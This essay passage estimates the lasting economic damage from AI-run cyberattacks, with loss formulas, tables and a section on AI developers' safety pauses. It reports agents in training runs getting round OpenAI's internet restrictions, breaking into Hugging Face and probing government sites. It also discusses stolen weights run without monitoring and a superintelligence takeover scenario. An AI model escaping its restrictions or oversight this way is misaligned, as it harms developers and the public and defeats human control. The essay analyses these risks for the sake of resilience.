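They also differ on how easily the rest of the economy can work around the damage. Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Sybil Logic Bomb Cyber Catastrophe Scenario* (2014) starts from the fact that many of the world's largest companies depend on the same few software providers. Eling similarly warns of a chain reaction across the economy in *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*. The NotPetya study partly supports both sides, since customers with few alternative suppliers lost a lot and those with many lost nothing measurable. Businesses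 have few alternatives to the payment system, so losses from an attack on it could spread further than NotPetya's did.

The $3.5 trillion estimate covers five years of economic losses, while many estimates of past attacks cover little more than the first months. If past attacks caused lasting losses that nobody measured, the historical total is too low.

Both sides have a commercial interest. Lloyd's is a market for cyber insurance, and Johansmeyer, who arranges some cyber reinsurance, believes that exaggerated fears keep investors out of that business. Johansmeyer objects that the scenarios extrapolate a long way from very little data. That is a fair reason to distrust a figure as precise as $3.5 trillion, but the lack of data also makes it hard to set an upper limit on future losses. Nearly all the recorded events also predate AI agents that can attack more than a thousand organisations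 in a few weeks.

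## How much a short AI attack would matter years later

A simple formula combines the evidence on closures, repair costs and lost customers:

expected long-run loss = q + (1 − q)(c + g)

Here q is the chance of exit that the attack adds to the ordinary chance, and exit counts as a total loss. Survivors bear a one-off loss c and a lasting loss g, both measured as shares of the organisation's value just before the attack. If an attack adds a 10% chance of exit, and survivors lose 10% of their value once and another 3% through lasting damage, the expected loss is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.13, or 21.7%.

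The attack window is not in the formula because it matters only through its effect on q, c and g.

Counting exit as a total loss sometimes overstates the damage. Knight Capital's owners, for example, kept about 36% of their shares' earlier value.

### Three firms

The table gives a central value for each input, with a range in brackets. Most of the central values are guesses, and the ranges are judgements about which values fit the evidence.

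| | Large listed firm | Small firm with thin cash | Small firm in a common shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added chance of exit (q) | 0.1% (0–1%) | 10% (2–25%) | 20% (2–60%) |
| One-off loss (c) | 0.5% (0.2–1.5%) | 10% (2–20%) | 15% (5–30%) |
| Lasting loss (g) | 0.4% (0–3.5%) | 3% (0–10%) | 3% (0–10%) |
| Expected long-run loss | 1% (0.2–6%) | 22% (4–48%) | 34% (7–76%) |

For the large firm, the total is about 1%, judging by share prices, which already reflect investors' estimates of the chance of exit when they fall. The split of that 1% between the three inputs is a guess. The low value for c is based on a bill the size of MGM's at a company worth $58 billion, and the high value on a complete stop for four weeks. With the high value for g, c and g add up to 5%, about the gap that ISS STOXX found a year after data breaches. Mutallimov and colleagues cite a 2021 study that found losses of as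 much as 15% to 18% over a year, which would put the total far above this range, but one such result is weak evidence because share prices are so noisy over a year.

The figures for the small firm are for an attack that stops most of its work for several weeks, so the central value for q is well above the rough 2% for breaches in general. The high value for q, 25%, roughly matches the effect of severe storm damage on businesses in Mississippi. If the firm is worth half a year's sales (another guess), a one-off loss of 10% of its value equals 5% of its annual sales. No study has measured g for small private firms. The high value for g, 10%, comes from surviving plants in Kobe, whose losses included the effects of a citywide slump.

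In a common shock, q depends mostly on the queue for repairs and on emergency credit. The worked example of the queue gave failure rates from 0 to 60%, while few providers closed after the Change Healthcare attack. The central value of 20% is the least certain number in the table. The one-off loss is higher than for a firm attacked alone because the firm waits longer for repairs. The lasting loss could be lower, because rivals that have also stopped can't take the firm's customers, or higher, because those customers may have less to spend.

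Raising any input by one percentage point adds nearly a point to the expected loss, so the input with the widest range matters most. In the next table, one input at a time moves from its low value to its high value while the other two stay at their central values.

| Input that changes | Large listed firm | Small firm with thin cash | Small firm in a common shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added chance of exit (q) | 0.9–1.9% | 15–35% | 20–67% |
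| One-off loss (c) | 0.7–2.0% | 15–31% | 26–46% |
| Lasting loss (g) | 0.6–4.1% | 19–28% | 32–40% |

The large firm's long-term loss depends mainly on whether a few customers leave for good, while a small firm's depends mainly on whether it closes. Reducing a small firm's chance of closure can therefore help it more than reducing its one-off loss. US disaster loans cut the chance of closure by 13 percentage points. If a loan did the same for the small firm in a common shock, its expected loss would fall from 34% to 24%, compared with 28% if its one-off loss were halved.

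### What the attacker keeps

The formula measures only the victim's loss. Even after the victim restores its systems, the attacker may still have money or secrets from the attack, or a way back in.

Even if an insurer repays a victim in full, the thief keeps the ransom. Caesars paid $15 million. One AI-run campaign in autumn 2026 cost $50 for each company breached, and at that rate $15 million would pay for 300,000 break-ins. Few criminals could find that many worthwhile targets, but one who has been paid once is unlikely to be short of money for the next attack.

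Attackers could also copy an AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* describes AI as a target for sophisticated attackers with strategic aims. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which an attacker with a ten-gigabit connection could copy in about 27 minutes if nobody noticed the traffic. The developer would still have a copy and might lose less than an hour of work.

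The thief could then run the model without the developer's monitoring. heise's *AI Safety Report 2026* notes that safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and the same would be true of stolen models. The thief's advantage shrinks as the field advances, and ends once equally good models are freely available. But even if that takes only three months, the thief could do a great deal of harm in that time, and the victims might take years to recover.

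Hidden access is more dangerous when an attacker has it in many places. The hacker whose AI agents got into about 100 companies in a few weeks could have left a way back into each one. Each company might have restored its systems and considered itself recovered. If the hacker had then used all of that access on the same day, the small incidents would have become a common shock to all the companies.

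A short outage can also give a rival a lasting lead. Suppose a two-day outage makes a firm miss the deadline for a ten-year contract, and a rival wins it. The firm's own loss belongs in g, but the formula leaves out what the rival can do with the extra money and experience. This may matter more if the rival is a hostile state or a company racing to build a powerful technology.

### What a halt costs an AI developer

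AI developers are in such a race, and OpenAI's pause in autumn 2026 gives some idea of how far a halt sets a developer back, although an outside attack didn't cause it. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that an agent in a training run had got round the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September. It resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

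The length of the halt is known, but not how much it hurt OpenAI's competitive position. OpenAI said the harm was real, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese news report. But OpenAI had a reason to emphasise the harm, because it was also arguing for shared safety standards that would stop cautious developers from falling behind.

An 11-day delay is 3% of a year, but it can be a much larger share of a developer's lead over a rival. Suppose a developer's next model would have been the best available for 60 days before a rival overtook it. If the launch slips by 11 days and the rival's does not, the developer loses 18% of its time in the lead. If the model would have led for only ten days, the same delay would eliminate the lead.

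Fast progress does not by itself make the delay grow. If a developer's models double in capability every 120 days on some measure (an illustrative rate), an 11-day halt leaves them about 6% less capable on any later date than they would otherwise have been. The developer stays 11 days behind its old schedule, and falls further behind only if the halt makes it lose something it needs for later progress, such as customers, staff or computer chips. It can catch up a little if researchers use the halt to plan their next experiments.

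The official length of a pause can understate the disruption. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI restricted much of its research. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. But on 18 August, many other workloads were still waiting to move to safer systems, and the largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

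New safeguards may slow OpenAI more than the halt did. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checked. With a fixed amount of computing power, a developer that monitors everything can therefore do only 83% (1/1.2) as much of that activity. The lost 17% is equivalent to about 61 days a year. This loss applies only to monitored work, and OpenAI can buy more computers. It would also probably have needed better monitoring eventually, so the loss can't all be attributed to the incident.

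A halt sets a developer back less if its rivals slow down too. In August, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But by the end of November, 凤凰网 was reporting that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by six weeks, though not because of an incident. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Six weeks is longer than OpenAI's 11-day and two-week pauses combined. The companies stopped different kinds of work, so the figures are not directly comparable, but OpenAI may have lost little or no ground to Anthropic.

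An attacker who destroyed a training run could cause a longer delay than any of these pauses. If the attacker deleted every saved copy of the model on day 60 of a 90-day run, the developer would lose 60 days, more than five times the length of OpenAI's September halt. Saving a copy offline each night would limit the loss to a day at most. Tampering is harder to recover from. A developer that can't tell whether an intruder altered the training data may have to discard the run even though nothing is missing, much as browser makers had to reject all of DigiNotar's certificates.

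Better monitoring can limit this damage if the attack is slow enough. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they must pause the run. A pause an hour after detection could interrupt a ten-hour intrusion, but it would come too late in Kennedy's unconfirmed 14-minute case.

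OpenAI also expects to halt again. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) counted the September pause as the second in three months. Four 11-day halts a year would take up 12% of a developer's time, so the one-off losses would together come close to a lasting one.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

The same question arises for whole societies, where the worst outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause one.

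In a decisive catastrophe, one abrupt event does the damage. The usual example is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, with goals that conflict with human survival. As it acquires computers, factories and power stations, it gets better at acquiring more, and people become less able to stop it. The takeover could be short, but its effects would be permanent because nobody would be able to start a recovery.

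In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until one more causes a collapse. Kasirzadeh imagines that by 2040, AI has damaged public trust, employment and financial stability. An AI-run attack then shuts down power grids on three continents, and governments are too weak and divided to restore order. A healthier society might have recovered quickly from the same blackout.

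Kasirzadeh draws this path as a zigzag, in which society partly recovers from each disruption but becomes more fragile overall. Similarly, a firm that survives an attack by spending its savings may return to normal sales but be much less likely to survive the next attack. A study that measured only sales would not detect this.

Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies to this objection that the modern world is much more closely connected, and points to how fast Covid-19 spread and disrupted supply chains. That shows a shock can reach every country, but not that the world can't recover. Most economies did recover from the pandemic, although no opponent was trying to stop them. The 2040 scenario is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh calls for simulations to test the idea.

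Some researchers think societies can absorb short shocks, at least with preparation. Johansmeyer is the most optimistic of them, arguing that people can reverse most cyber damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review, is more conditional. According to CADE Project's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, it concludes that layered safeguards are needed, together with measures to make society more resilient. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a list of research priorities, has chapters on societal resilience and on controlling AI systems.

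Governments have begun to prepare for such shocks too. *List of Companies Impacted by Rise in Cyber Attacks* (Rooprai, Shekhar and Kanatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the White House announced a group in which AI developers and critical infrastructure operators would share information about vulnerabilities and coordinate responses. The same week, a cyberattack led the dairy company Fairlife to suspend production in the United States.

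Others doubt that people would be able to manage the recovery. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that even a well-behaved AI could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Their concern is control in general, not cyberattacks, but it is a reason to doubt that evidence from earthquakes and ordinary hackers applies to AI attacks.

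The Safety Report offers some support to both sides. It calls for resilience but also warns that autonomous agents make it harder for people to step in before a failure causes harm, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards* explains. That warning is about the first strike, and whether societies could recover also depends on what happens afterwards.

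### Strikes during the recovery

Japan's bombed cities recovered only after the raids had ended, but Ukraine recovered from two cyberattacks on its power grid while the conflict continued. Hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in December 2015 and to part of Kyiv a year later. Staff restored it within about six hours the first time and about an hour the second, partly by operating switches by hand. So a capable adversary does not always prevent recovery, though an AI adversary could differ in how often and in how many places it can strike.

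A second attack can ruin a firm that would have survived either attack alone. The firm in the earlier cash runway example survives a three-week outage with £80,000 left. If an identical attack follows at once, repairs cost another £80,000, which leaves nothing for wages.

Repeated strikes can also keep repairs from ever finishing. Suppose repairs take s weeks without interruption, strikes arrive at random at an average rate of λ a week, and each strike destroys all the progress so far. The expected time to finish is

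T = (e^(λs) − 1) / λ

| Average time between strikes | Expected time to finish three weeks of repairs |
|---|---|
| No further strikes | 3 weeks |
| 10 weeks | 3.5 weeks |
| 3 weeks | 5.2 weeks |
| 1 week | 19 weeks |
| Half a week | 201 weeks, or almost four years |

A three-week repair can take years if an attacker strikes twice a week, but strikes every ten weeks hardly delay it. AI agents make frequent strikes easier, which is the best reason to doubt that past recoveries are a good guide to recovery from AI attacks.

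The example is deliberately harsh because it assumes the victim never learns. In practice, staff can disconnect the machines, close the weakness that let the attacker in and rebuild from offline copies. Each step makes another strike less likely to succeed or saves some of the progress. But a society can't disconnect everything at once, and a victim that hasn't found the attacker's hidden access may not know which weakness to close.

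There is little evidence on how often attackers return or how much more harm they do when they do. Mutallimov and colleagues excluded repeat incidents at the same company within three years, so that one attack would not distort the measured effects of another. This means their study can't show whether a second attack does more damage than the first.

Faster repairs help far more against a persistent attacker than against one who strikes once. Halving a three-week repair time saves a week and a half if there are no further strikes. If there is a strike every week on average, it cuts the expected recovery time from 19 weeks to about three and a half.
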